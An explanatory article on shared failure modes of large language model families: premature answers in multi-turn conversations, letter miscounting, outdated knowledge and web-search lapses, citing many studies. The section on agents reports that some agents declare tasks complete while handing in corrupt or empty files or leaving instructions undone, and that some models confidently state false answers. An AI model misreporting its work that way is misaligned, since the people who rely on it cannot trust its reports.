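# Systematic failure modes shared across large language model families

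## What it means for different models to share a failure

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time by estimating what should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Competing companies build them with separate staff and partly different data, yet the products share some weaknesses. They tend to answer before doing the work a question needs, present old information as current, and leave out how uncertain their answers are.

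A model family is a set of models that one developer builds from a common line of training. Examples include Claude (Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Llama (Meta) and DeepSeek (from the Chinese company of the same name). The more closely families share a failure, the less likely users are to avoid it by switching suppliers or asking a second model.

### How developers make an assistant

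Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it web pages, books and computer code. Software first splits this text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and gives each distinct token a number. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. It has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

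Given a question, a pretrained model may well continue with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training, the later stages of training, turns it into a useful assistant. Developers usually start with example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Next, people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and developers use many such choices to train a separate model, called a reward model, to score answers. The assistant then produces answers, and training makes the ones that score highly more likely.

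For some tasks, a program can replace this kind of judge by checking whether a sum matches the known result or whether code passes its tests. The outcome serves as the reward. Developers rely heavily on such tasks to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Many current models also have an effort setting, which lets the provider or the user decide how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer one, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) used the "high" setting for both companies' models. Google has a similar control for Gemini, and *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Gemini at the minimal and high levels. The same model can therefore reason through a problem for one customer and answer another immediately.

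### Three failures in one answer

In an invented example, a woman asks an assistant in December 2026 how much it will cost two adults and two children to visit a museum. The assistant immediately answers €38, the price of two adult tickets at €14 and two child tickets at €5. It used prices from its training data and did not look for a family ticket, which cost €32 at the time. The museum has since raised its prices to €16 for an adult, €6 for a child and €36 for a family, so the right answer is €36.

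Fixing one failure would not have fixed the others. More work on the old prices would still have led to a wrong figure, €32. Using current prices without the comparison would have led to €44. The sentence also gives the woman no reason to check the figure. If the assistant had added that its prices dated from 2024 and might have changed, the figure would still have been wrong, but she would probably have opened the museum's website.

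The false €38 is a hallucination, a plausible false statement presented as fact. A model can instead abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Because models can abstain, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the common view that hallucinations are inevitable. A model can also qualify its answer with a stated confidence, in words or as a number. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

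### Systematic failures and random slips

An AI assistant usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A wrong answer with no pattern behind it is a random slip, and asking again will often correct it. A systematic failure recurs whenever the same conditions do, even if the question is reworded or asked on another day.

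A failure can be systematic even when the wrong answers vary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. It guessed in all three attempts, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

A single screenshot of a chatbot's mistake is weak evidence of a systematic failure. To show that a failure is systematic, a researcher has to ask the question many times, vary it, and count how often the model gets it wrong.

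### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest claim about a shared failure is that models fail in the same way. To support it, researchers test each model family on the relevant kind of question, though not necessarily on identical questions, and compare how often the failure occurs. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three companies' assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, although the answers had nothing in common.

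Total scores cannot establish the stronger claim that models fail on the same questions. Two models that each miss 200 questions out of 1,000 have the same score whether or not they miss the same ones. If the misses were independent, about 40 would overlap (20% of 20% of the test), so researchers need to compare results question by question and look for an overlap well above 40. Errors are called correlated when two models make them on the same questions more often than independent models would. Some overlap comes from difficulty, because certain questions are hard for any test-taker, so a high overlap does not by itself point to a common flaw in how companies train their models.

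The strongest claim is that models give the same wrong answer. To support it, researchers need each model's wrong answers and an estimate of how often the models would agree by chance. On a question with ten options, nine of them wrong, two models that picked wrong options at random would match one time in nine.

Models can miss the same questions without choosing the same wrong answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. All 37 missed 160 of the questions. Every model chose the same wrong option on only one of those, and 36 of the 37 did on six more. Still, seven questions with total or near-total agreement are far more than chance would produce. If the models had picked at random, the most popular wrong option would have attracted only about 23% of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025)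 also reports substantial agreement between pairs of models that are both wrong, and in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Anyone who had put the PGGB question to all three assistants would have seen their answers differ and suspected an error. When models give the same wrong answer, a second model's answer repeats the error and looks like confirmation.

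### Letter counting, a shared failure that faded

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked several assistants how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and told them to give just the number if they knew it. The correct answer is 1, but DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. A model that was right half the time would get all ten trials wrong only about once in a thousand, so bad luck is a poor explanation for DeepSeek-V3's result.

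Models from three companies failed on the same question in the same way, but one question cannot show that they generally fail on the same questions. Some of their wrong numbers also matched, but that doesn't mean much because a miscount in a short word has few plausible values, so models that miscount will often give the same wrong number.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company as DeepSeek-V3, got the answer right. It spelled the word out, compared each letter with D and counted one match. The other models were told to answer with only a number, so their answers could not include these steps.

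Tokens help explain why spelling a word out makes such a difference. A model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as four tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K), each represented by a number. The number for SEE doesn't show that the token contains two Es, so the model has to have learned that from its training text. Once the model has written the word letter by letter, the letters are separate items in its output, and it can go through them in order.

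Nearly all the large families process text in chunks called tokens, so tokens are a plausible cause of a failure the families share. Most developers use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens according to how frequent they are in text, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, but each family ends up with its own set. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or xAI's Grok.

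How much of the failure is due to tokenization is less settled than popular accounts suggest. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that anyone can download. One task was to give the length of a word, which, like counting a letter, requires access to the characters. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% on words that formed a single token to 46.2% on words of six tokens or more. Words with many tokens also tend to be long, so length probably accounts for part of the drop. A comparison with random strings of the same lengths is more informative. Random strings break into smaller tokens, about 1.9 characters each against 3.2 for English, which should make their letters easier to identify. Across the whole benchmark, random text was significantly easier than English in 23 of 197 comparisons and significantly harder in 2, while the other 172 showed no clear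 difference.

The results of *CharBench* (2025) suggest that tokenization is not the main cause. Models averaged 50.3% on its character tasks, and their success at counting depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred and more weakly on how the word was split into tokens. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, also doubts the tokenization explanation, because "strawberry", the most famous test word, is so common that its tokens must be familiar to any model. That objection seems weaker, since a model can encounter a token millions of times without encountering its spelling. But models can also miscount the letters of a word they have spelled correctly. In Opper's *How many r's in Strawberry?*, a poll of 11 models, Llama 4 Scout spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and then reported two r's instead of three. Two other models also answered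 two, and the remaining eight answered correctly.

By the end of 2025, the leading families no longer all failed to count the r's in "strawberry". Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 still found two, while Claude, Gemini, Grok and Qwen (from the Chinese company Alibaba) all found three. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now answer correctly. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got "strawberry" right but found two r's in "cranberry", which also has three. TechRadar suspected that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer for "strawberry". Alternatively, two years of jokes about the word may have put the right answer into the training text many times. Either way, "strawberry" has become a poor test, so the correct answers from four newer models, including GPT-5.5, in Opper's *How many r are in strawberry?* are weak evidence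 that these models can count letters in other words.

Some 2026 products still miscounted letters. In May, according to TechRound, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, said there were two p's in "Google", and the company called counting within words a known challenge for language models. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) described a September video in which ChatGPT's voice mode said "seventeen" has three e's instead of four, and repeated the error after spelling the word aloud. An OpenAI employee replied that the voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, not GPT-6. The older model could pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so.

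These are single tries, so they give little evidence of how often models fail. The systematic tests cover smaller models. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), older small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma lines (Gemma is Google's set of downloadable models) counted letters with close to the 33% accuracy of random guessing. Larger models do better on related tasks. When Larni and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 models four worked examples of the word-length task, accuracy rose from 69.8% for the smallest version to 95.8% for the largest. Reasoning usually helps too, but Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes less often with reasoning switched on (88.6%) than with it off (95.2%). The best of the eight models succeeded 6.75% of the time at copying out the passage between two given character positions in a long text.

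## Answering before the work is done

A model puts speed over accuracy when it commits to an answer that more reasoning, questioning or checking would have improved. This definition describes the model's behavior and assumes nothing about its motives. To establish that a model has done this, researchers need to show that the same model does better when it has more room to work or gets all the facts at once. Otherwise, a wrong answer may only mean that the problem was too hard for the model.

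A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so the work behind an answer depends largely on how many tokens the model writes first. Response time is a poor measure of that work because it also depends on the hardware. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic will run Claude Fable 5.2 about 2.5 times as fast for double the price, so a customer can pay for a shorter wait without reducing the model's reasoning.

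Letter counting was the simplest case. When Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to reply with only a number, it had no tokens in which to spell out the word. In longer exchanges, a model can cut the work short in more ways. It can guess a missing detail instead of asking for it, keep an early guess after new facts arrive, skip a check, or declare a task finished while part of it remains. Length penalties and cost pressure in training encourage some of these failures.

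### A question in five pieces

The largest experiment on premature answers tested conversations in which the user supplies the facts gradually. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 single-message instructions from existing tests and split each into several short messages, called shards.

One example is a school arithmetic problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs five hours. In the version split across several messages, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In four later messages, the user adds that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he needs 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

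A model that answers after the fourth message will divide 60 by 20 and reply "three hours". After the fifth message, it should start the calculation again, which gives five hours in one step. It may instead keep its first answer and add the 1.2 hours Jay needs to replace the 24 snowballs that melt in three hours. The result, 4.2 hours, is too low because snowballs keep melting during the extra time. Repeating this correction would bring the answer gradually closer to five hours.

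In the experiment, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It had the full set of shards and released at most one per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The model under test received no hint that more facts were coming. A conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out. The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times in each format on 15 models, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

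Splitting the instructions cut the models' scores by 39% on average. Models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received the same shards as a bulleted list in one message, so the rewording does not account for the drop. For each of the eight families, the table gives the results of the model that scored highest on the original instructions.

| Model (developer) | Shards in one message, % of original score | Shards over several messages, % of original score |
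|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 97.9 | 61.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 100.4 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 100.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 91.0 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 103.6 | 60.8 |
| Command A (Cohere) | 97.3 | 60.4 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 99.0 | 61.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B (Ai2) | 86.5 | 50.5 |

Seven of the eight models kept between 60% and 67% of their original score, a narrow range for products from competing companies. Their results on individual tasks varied more than these averages suggest. On commands to other software, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3, while GPT-4.1 fell only from 94.7 to 62.9. On table captions, Gemini lost little, falling from 54.8 to 46.2. The results support the claim that model families fail in the same way, but not that they fail on the same instructions.

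Two further tests narrow down the cause. Laban and colleagues split each of 31 instructions into versions with two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models did worse even with two pieces. Neither did worse on a translation task in which the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time. Each new pair of sentences only adds to the translation, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer. The drop therefore appears when a late fact should make the model revise what it has already written, and a long conversation alone is not enough to cause it.

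### Early guesses that stay

On the database and software-command tasks, models usually attempted a complete answer on the first turn, when they had only the general request. The timing varied more on the coding and maths tasks, so Laban and colleagues could compare early and late attempts. When the first attempt came in the first fifth of a conversation's turns, the average score was 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when their first attempt came late.

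This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of waiting. The models weren't assigned to answer early or late, and the problems they answered early may differ from the rest. Also, a correct answer ended the conversation, so if the researchers measured progress against the actual number of turns, a correct first attempt would count as late, however early it came.

Better evidence comes from a variant in which the user ended the conversation by restating every fact in a single message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 across four tasks, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same facts as a list in a new conversation. The latest message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the 14-point difference comes from the earlier conversation, including the model's own attempts. For GPT-4o-mini the difference was 18 points. Restating the facts given so far at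 every turn helped less, raising GPT-4o's score to 65.3.

A model reads the whole conversation each time it replies, including its own first guess, and nothing marks that guess as provisional. Traces of abandoned guesses remain even in successful work. Correct programs averaged 850 characters when the instruction was split across the conversation, compared with 668 when the model had the full instruction from the start.

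When instructions were split across a conversation, the models could still solve the problems, but less consistently. Laban and colleagues measured each model's near-best result over ten runs (the 90th percentile) and the gap between that and its near-worst (the 10th). Near-best results fell by 16%, while the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Reducing the randomness in how a model picks its tokens did not solve this. With randomness at its minimum, GPT-4o's gap shrank from 17.8 points to 2.8 on complete instructions, but stayed near 30 in split conversations, even when the simulated user was on the same setting. One different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it. Laban and colleagues recommend that users start a new conversation and put all their requirements in one message.

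They also suspect that real conversations go worse than their simulations, since real users wander off the subject and may never supply the missing fact. That is plausible, but a real user may also object to a wrong answer, whereas the simulated user only revealed the next shard.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the diagnosis. It argues that models make early assumptions and give tentative answers because developers tune them to an average user, and they then fail to adapt to a particular user's habits, so the behavior is not simply a mistake. It proposes rewriting the user's messages before the model answers, which recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. Early drafts can still be useful, since someone who asks for a function may find it easier to correct a draft than to answer six questions. In the restatement test, however,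 an early draft continued to lower scores after the user had supplied all the details. A draft that the model could discard would do less harm, and rewriting may work partly because it gathers scattered facts into one place.

As of May 2026, even frontier models still did worse when facts arrived over several turns, according to *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026). The paper's own experiments used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from four families (Llama, Qwen, Phi and OLMo). The researchers gave one copy of each model the whole task in a single message, and trained a second copy, which received the same facts over several turns, to answer as the first did. After training, the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. No stronger model had supplied the answers, so the models must already have had the skill. The 39% figure comes from models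 of 2024 and 2025 and should not be applied to Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Guessing instead of asking

The obvious first reply to the snowball problem is to ask how fast Jay works and how many snowballs he needs, but models seldom do this. Laban and colleagues cite a study of conversation logs by Shaikh and colleagues, which found people 15 times more likely than models to ask a follow-up question. They also cite Herlihy and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 tended to answer directly even when the request left out something important. *SeDT* (2026) describes this habit as assuming the most likely interpretation and replying at once, often incorrectly. It distinguishes the habit from hedging, where the model stays vague to avoid committing itself when the request is incomplete.

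Incomplete requests are normal. Laban and colleagues report that when Chang and colleagues hired people to put fully specified problems to a chatbot in their own words, the participants included all the information only 34% of the time.

A model can fail to notice that information is missing, or notice and fill the gap itself instead of asking. Work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues on coding agents, also in that review, suggests that noticing is harder. The agents resolved more software problems when they could obtain extra information, but had difficulty telling which instructions were ambiguous. If that holds generally, an instruction to "ask when unsure" will help only with the gaps that the model detects.

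A model that asked about everything would be tiresome, and for a dinner recipe the most likely reading of the request is usually good enough. A question is worth asking when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the nuisance of being asked. Anthropic's developer team, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, advised programmers to let Claude Fable 5 interview them about a project before it starts. This advice comes from the company that makes the model and doesn't measure how well the model asks. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz judges that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted.

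### Instructions to be brief

Sometimes the person giving the instructions cuts the work short. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on the Paris company Giskard's benchmark of the same name, which covers false statements, bias and harmful content. One part compares the same models under two system instructions (text that an operator places ahead of the user's messages), one neutral and one asking for concise answers.

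Most of the models became less reliable when they had to be brief. In the worst cases their resistance to hallucination dropped by 20%, according to a report on Giskard's account by DIGIT, a technology news site, though a typical model lost less. Only the instruction changed, and the same model did better when it could answer at greater length, so the test meets the standard set out above.

Giskard's explanation, as summarised by the news site ITdaily, is that a short reply leaves little room to identify a false assumption in a question and say why it is wrong. This explanation fits questions based on a complicated historical myth better than those that a single clause could correct. A second cause is likely in models that do not reason before they reply. These models work through the problem in the visible answer, so limiting its length removes steps from the calculation.

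Brevity does harm when it removes a correction or a step of the working. Shorter replies were associated with scores 10% to 50% higher on five of the six tasks in the conversations of Laban and colleagues, but the models chose their own length there. Their short replies were often single questions, and their long ones tended to contain more assumptions. Developers pay for every token a model writes, so operators may be tempted to add "be concise" to a prompt, and users of the product may never know it is there.

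### Agents that stop early

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a file, reads the result and chooses again. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is done. Unless the system includes a separate test, the model that did the work also decides when to stop, and it can write that the task is done when it isn't.

In October 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a test of agents on real freelance projects, including product design, game development and data analysis. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that the best agent, Manus, produced work acceptable to a reasonable client on 2.5% of its projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%. Some of the rejected work was poor, which suggests a lack of skill. Other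 submissions seem premature, because agents turned in corrupt or empty files and left parts of the instructions undone (Tech Brew, 2025). Opening the files first would have shown that they were corrupt or empty. The percentages are more than a year old and greatly understate what agents can do now.

Failures of this kind also occur when several agents divide a task between them. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular systems in which agents with set roles exchange messages. They developed a classification of failures, called MAST, by closely reading 150 records of the systems' work, then applied it to more than 1,600. Three of its categories correspond to the failures in this section: not asking for clarification, ending the task prematurely, and verifying the result incompletely or not at all. A fourth, incorrect verification, covers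 checks that were done but were wrong, so a system with an agent dedicated to checking can still let errors through.

Two papers from October 2026 report similar patterns. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* studies agents that represent different parties and hold private information. It lists agents that submit their work while still waiting for another agent to answer a request, which it matches to MAST's premature ending, and agents that never recheck. In another of its categories, an agent detects a problem but nothing is done about it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that failures came from premature agreement and ignored corrections as well as from faulty reasoning. Agents that agree too soon resemble a single model that keeps its first guess, but their agreement looks like confirmation.

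The strongest current models also fall short on real work at Epoch AI, a research group. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. An earlier report by Hong, *Can AI automate Epoch?* (2026), found that frontier models handle well-defined tasks reliably and fail on more open-ended ones. Either a lack of skill or premature stopping could explain that pattern. A well-defined task usually comes with a way to tell when it is complete, but on an open-ended task the model has to judge for itself whether the work is good enough.

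Some models check their work more than their predecessors did. Mowshowitz quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, describing Fable 5 as the first model he had used that took measurements, added logs and verified that a bug was gone "before declaring victory". Cherny said nothing in the tool's instructions told the model to do so. This is one employee's impression of his own company's product, but he also implicitly admits that the earlier models he had used did not check their work this way.

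### Effort settings and routing

A higher effort setting generally allows more reasoning tokens, which take time and cost money. Anthropic recommended "high" as the default for Fable 5 and advised customers to save the next level, "xhigh", for their hardest problems. By the time Fable 5.2 appeared, Anthropic was recommending a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, at medium effort for most tasks, as Mowshowitz reports. Customers who follow such advice get less than the maximum reasoning, which is a sensible trade-off for most tasks.

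Comparisons between models depend on the setting each one runs at. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 leads an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis at its maximum setting, but one step down, at xhigh, it ties with its rivals on 62 points. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI compared Astra at xhigh with Fable 5.2 at maximum when it launched the model, and reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at about 5% of the cost per task. Customers can't infer from a result at one setting how the model will perform at another, and many published scores come from settings that few people use for everyday questions.

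Routing is the automatic choice of which model handles a request. A service can send simple questions to a small, fast model and the rest to a more expensive one. The weakness is that the router has to judge how hard a question is before any model has tried to answer it. It is most likely to misroute questions that look easy but are not, such as how many e's are in "seventeen".

In a documented case from September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode gave a wrong count. The older model behind it answered without passing the question to a stronger one, and the user had no reason to doubt that they were talking to OpenAI's latest model.

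Even in formal tests, the model a product is named after may not be the only one used. In the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2's score covered 113 of the 122 tasks because the leaderboard excluded nine that involved a fallback model. IBTimes UK does not give the reason for the switch, which may have had nothing to do with speed.

### When more reasoning does not help

A model can also overthink, continuing to reason after it has reached a good answer. This takes extra time and sometimes makes the final answer less accurate, so setting every model to maximum effort is not a good general remedy for premature answers.

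Checking its answers can raise a model's accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones. Suppose that checking corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones. If the model first gets 500 of 1,000 hard questions right, checking corrects 200 answers and spoils 20. If it first gets 950 of 1,000 easy questions right, checking corrects 20 and spoils 38. Extra reasoning raises accuracy only when it corrects more answers than it spoils, and on easy questions there are few errors to correct.

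Qwen3.6-27B was less accurate on palindromes with reasoning switched on, which fits this pattern, but one model on one task is weak evidence for a general rule.

Extra reasoning did not protect models in the split conversations. Laban and colleagues tested two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and their scores fell by 36% and 39%, about as much as those of the other models. The reasoning models' replies were also 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with what the user had said. Reasoning also can't supply a fact the user hasn't given yet, such as how fast Jay's snowballs melt. Both models date from early 2025, so later ones may use their reasoning to notice what is missing.

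Time spent is also a poor guide when comparing different models. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at roughly 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly 75 minutes. A better model can get a better result with less work, but this does not mean that either model would improve if it worked for less time.

Extra work seems to help most when it brings in new information. In its review of earlier studies, *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but can often fix an error once someone tells them where it is. A failed test or an answer from the user provides that kind of help, but re-examining the same incomplete facts usually does not.

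## Old information presented as current

A model presents old information as current when it gives an answer that used to be true without mentioning that it may have changed. Reasoning for longer doesn't update the facts the model works from. The survey *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (2026) calls this "outdatedness hallucination". The museum assistant made this error when it gave old ticket prices. The error is hard to catch because the answer is plausible and real web pages often support it.

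### How a model's knowledge ages

A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, and the developer then spends months on post-training and testing. Anthropic gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4 and released the model in May 2025, so its knowledge was already about four months out of date at release. Customers may keep using a model for a year or more after its release.

Coverage of events also thins out in the months before the training cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, first in news reports and later in encyclopedia entries, court judgments and books. When a developer collects training data, less has been written about recent events than will be eventually.

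Old pages also stay online after a fact changes. Suppose that 900 pages in the training data name a museum's former director and 100 name the new one. A model trained to predict those pages will tend to give the former director's name. A date in the question may change the answer, but many questions don't include one.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured how models' knowledge declines over time. They had DeepSeek-V3 draft about 8,400 questions from news articles published between 2021 and 2025. After checking the drafts by hand, they kept 1,713 questions whose answers nobody could have predicted, roughly seven for each week. Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". DeepSeek-V3 also graded the answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers then used a statistical method to find the dates when a model's average score suddenly dropped.

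Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. The second drop fits the declared cutoff, but the first came almost two years earlier, and a user who knew only that cutoff would not expect it. xAI's Grok-4 stayed near 1.7 until late 2024, without an earlier drop.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that an early drop may mark the boundary between two stages of a model's training. Their results give some reason to doubt this, because at least eleven models from nine companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, have a drop dated 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine separate training schedules are unlikely to coincide so closely. A common cause is more plausible, perhaps a change in the web data that many developers use or in the difficulty of the questions.

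### Stated and effective cutoffs

A model's stated cutoff is the date its developer announces. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that the model matches most closely. One model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, tax law and football.

To find it, they used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a passage of N tokens, it is

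perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data has a low perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of every version, dropped the most extreme values, and averaged the rest by month. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services withhold, but it does not need the training data.

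Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. The RedPajama model matched versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

The gap came from the training data. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023, mostly from general web crawls. A crawl made in 2023 contains many copies of articles as they stood years earlier. The software used to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in details such as spacing or citation numbers.

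The Pile included its Wikipedia copy three times, which helped it outweigh older versions. When Cheng and colleagues tested models trained on the Pile without those repeats, the effective cutoff was earlier. This is good evidence that the number of copies matters, not just whether the newest version is present. The models are now old, and developers may have changed how they prepare data.

### Models that misjudge the date

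A language model has no clock, so it can get today's date only from the operator's instructions, the user or a search result. Otherwise it has to infer the date from its training text, all of which is older than the conversation. That text contains little about the last months before the training cutoff, so the model's most likely guess may be well before the cutoff.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tests this with two kinds of prompts. Some give a month and a weekday, and the model fills in the current year. Others ask when a famous event happened, such as the announcement of the iPhone, and then ask for today's date.

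A model's error about the current date can also affect answers to questions that don't ask about the date. If the model treats the current year as 2024, a 2024 price appears current, so nothing prompts the model to search for a newer price or warn that it may have changed.

Some models also misreport their own cutoffs. According to Pęzik and colleagues, OpenAI declared a cutoff of July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, but the model's scores fell in September 2023, and it gave its own cutoff as September 2021. That was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and many web pages mention it, so gpt-oss-120b may be repeating what people wrote about the older model. GPT-4o and four Llama models gave the dates their developers had declared.

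The families also differed in how often they declined to answer questions about events after their cutoffs. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%, gpt-oss-120b declined 32%, and Google's small Gemma 3-4B declined 13%. Two models from one company can therefore differ more than the leading models of rival companies do.

A question about a specific recent event makes the risk of outdated information obvious, so high refusal rates on such questions are limited evidence of how models handle less obvious cases. Pęzik and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B indirectly on a limit for lead in workers' blood that the European Union had adopted in February 2024. They asked whether factory workers with a certain level needed attention, without hinting at a recent change. The model applied older and less protective American thresholds, and did not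 mention the EU limit or that its information might be out of date.

### Where web search fails

Search can supply information a model has not learned, but only if the model runs a search, writes a suitable query, picks the right pages, reads them and bases its answer on them.

Models usually search when a question requires it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites work by Kale in which four models from two families searched for 87.5% to 93.9% of such questions and relied on memory for the rest.

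A search can also make an answer worse, because outdated pages have had more time to gather links and can outrank new ones. According to a summary in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that outdated documents can cause a model to give wrong answers to questions it answered correctly without them.

The right page is often in the search results, but the model does not open it. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts from sports, finance, medicine and other fields that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff among the models they tested. On 8 August, they gave GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, the date and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and answered that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. It cited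 an old article on PayPal's website. Because the question included the date, a wrong guess about the year cannot explain the error.

Luna, using OpenAI's search, answered from the short extracts in the results list 53.6% of the time. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six set-ups of downloadable models the same ten results for each fact, always including a page with the correct answer. The share of answers given without opening a page ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for Qwen3-8B. Across all seven, 6.4% of the answers based on extracts alone were outdated, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. For the downloadable models on sports questions, 20.2% of answers based on extracts alone were outdated, compared with 2.1% when the model opened and cited a page.

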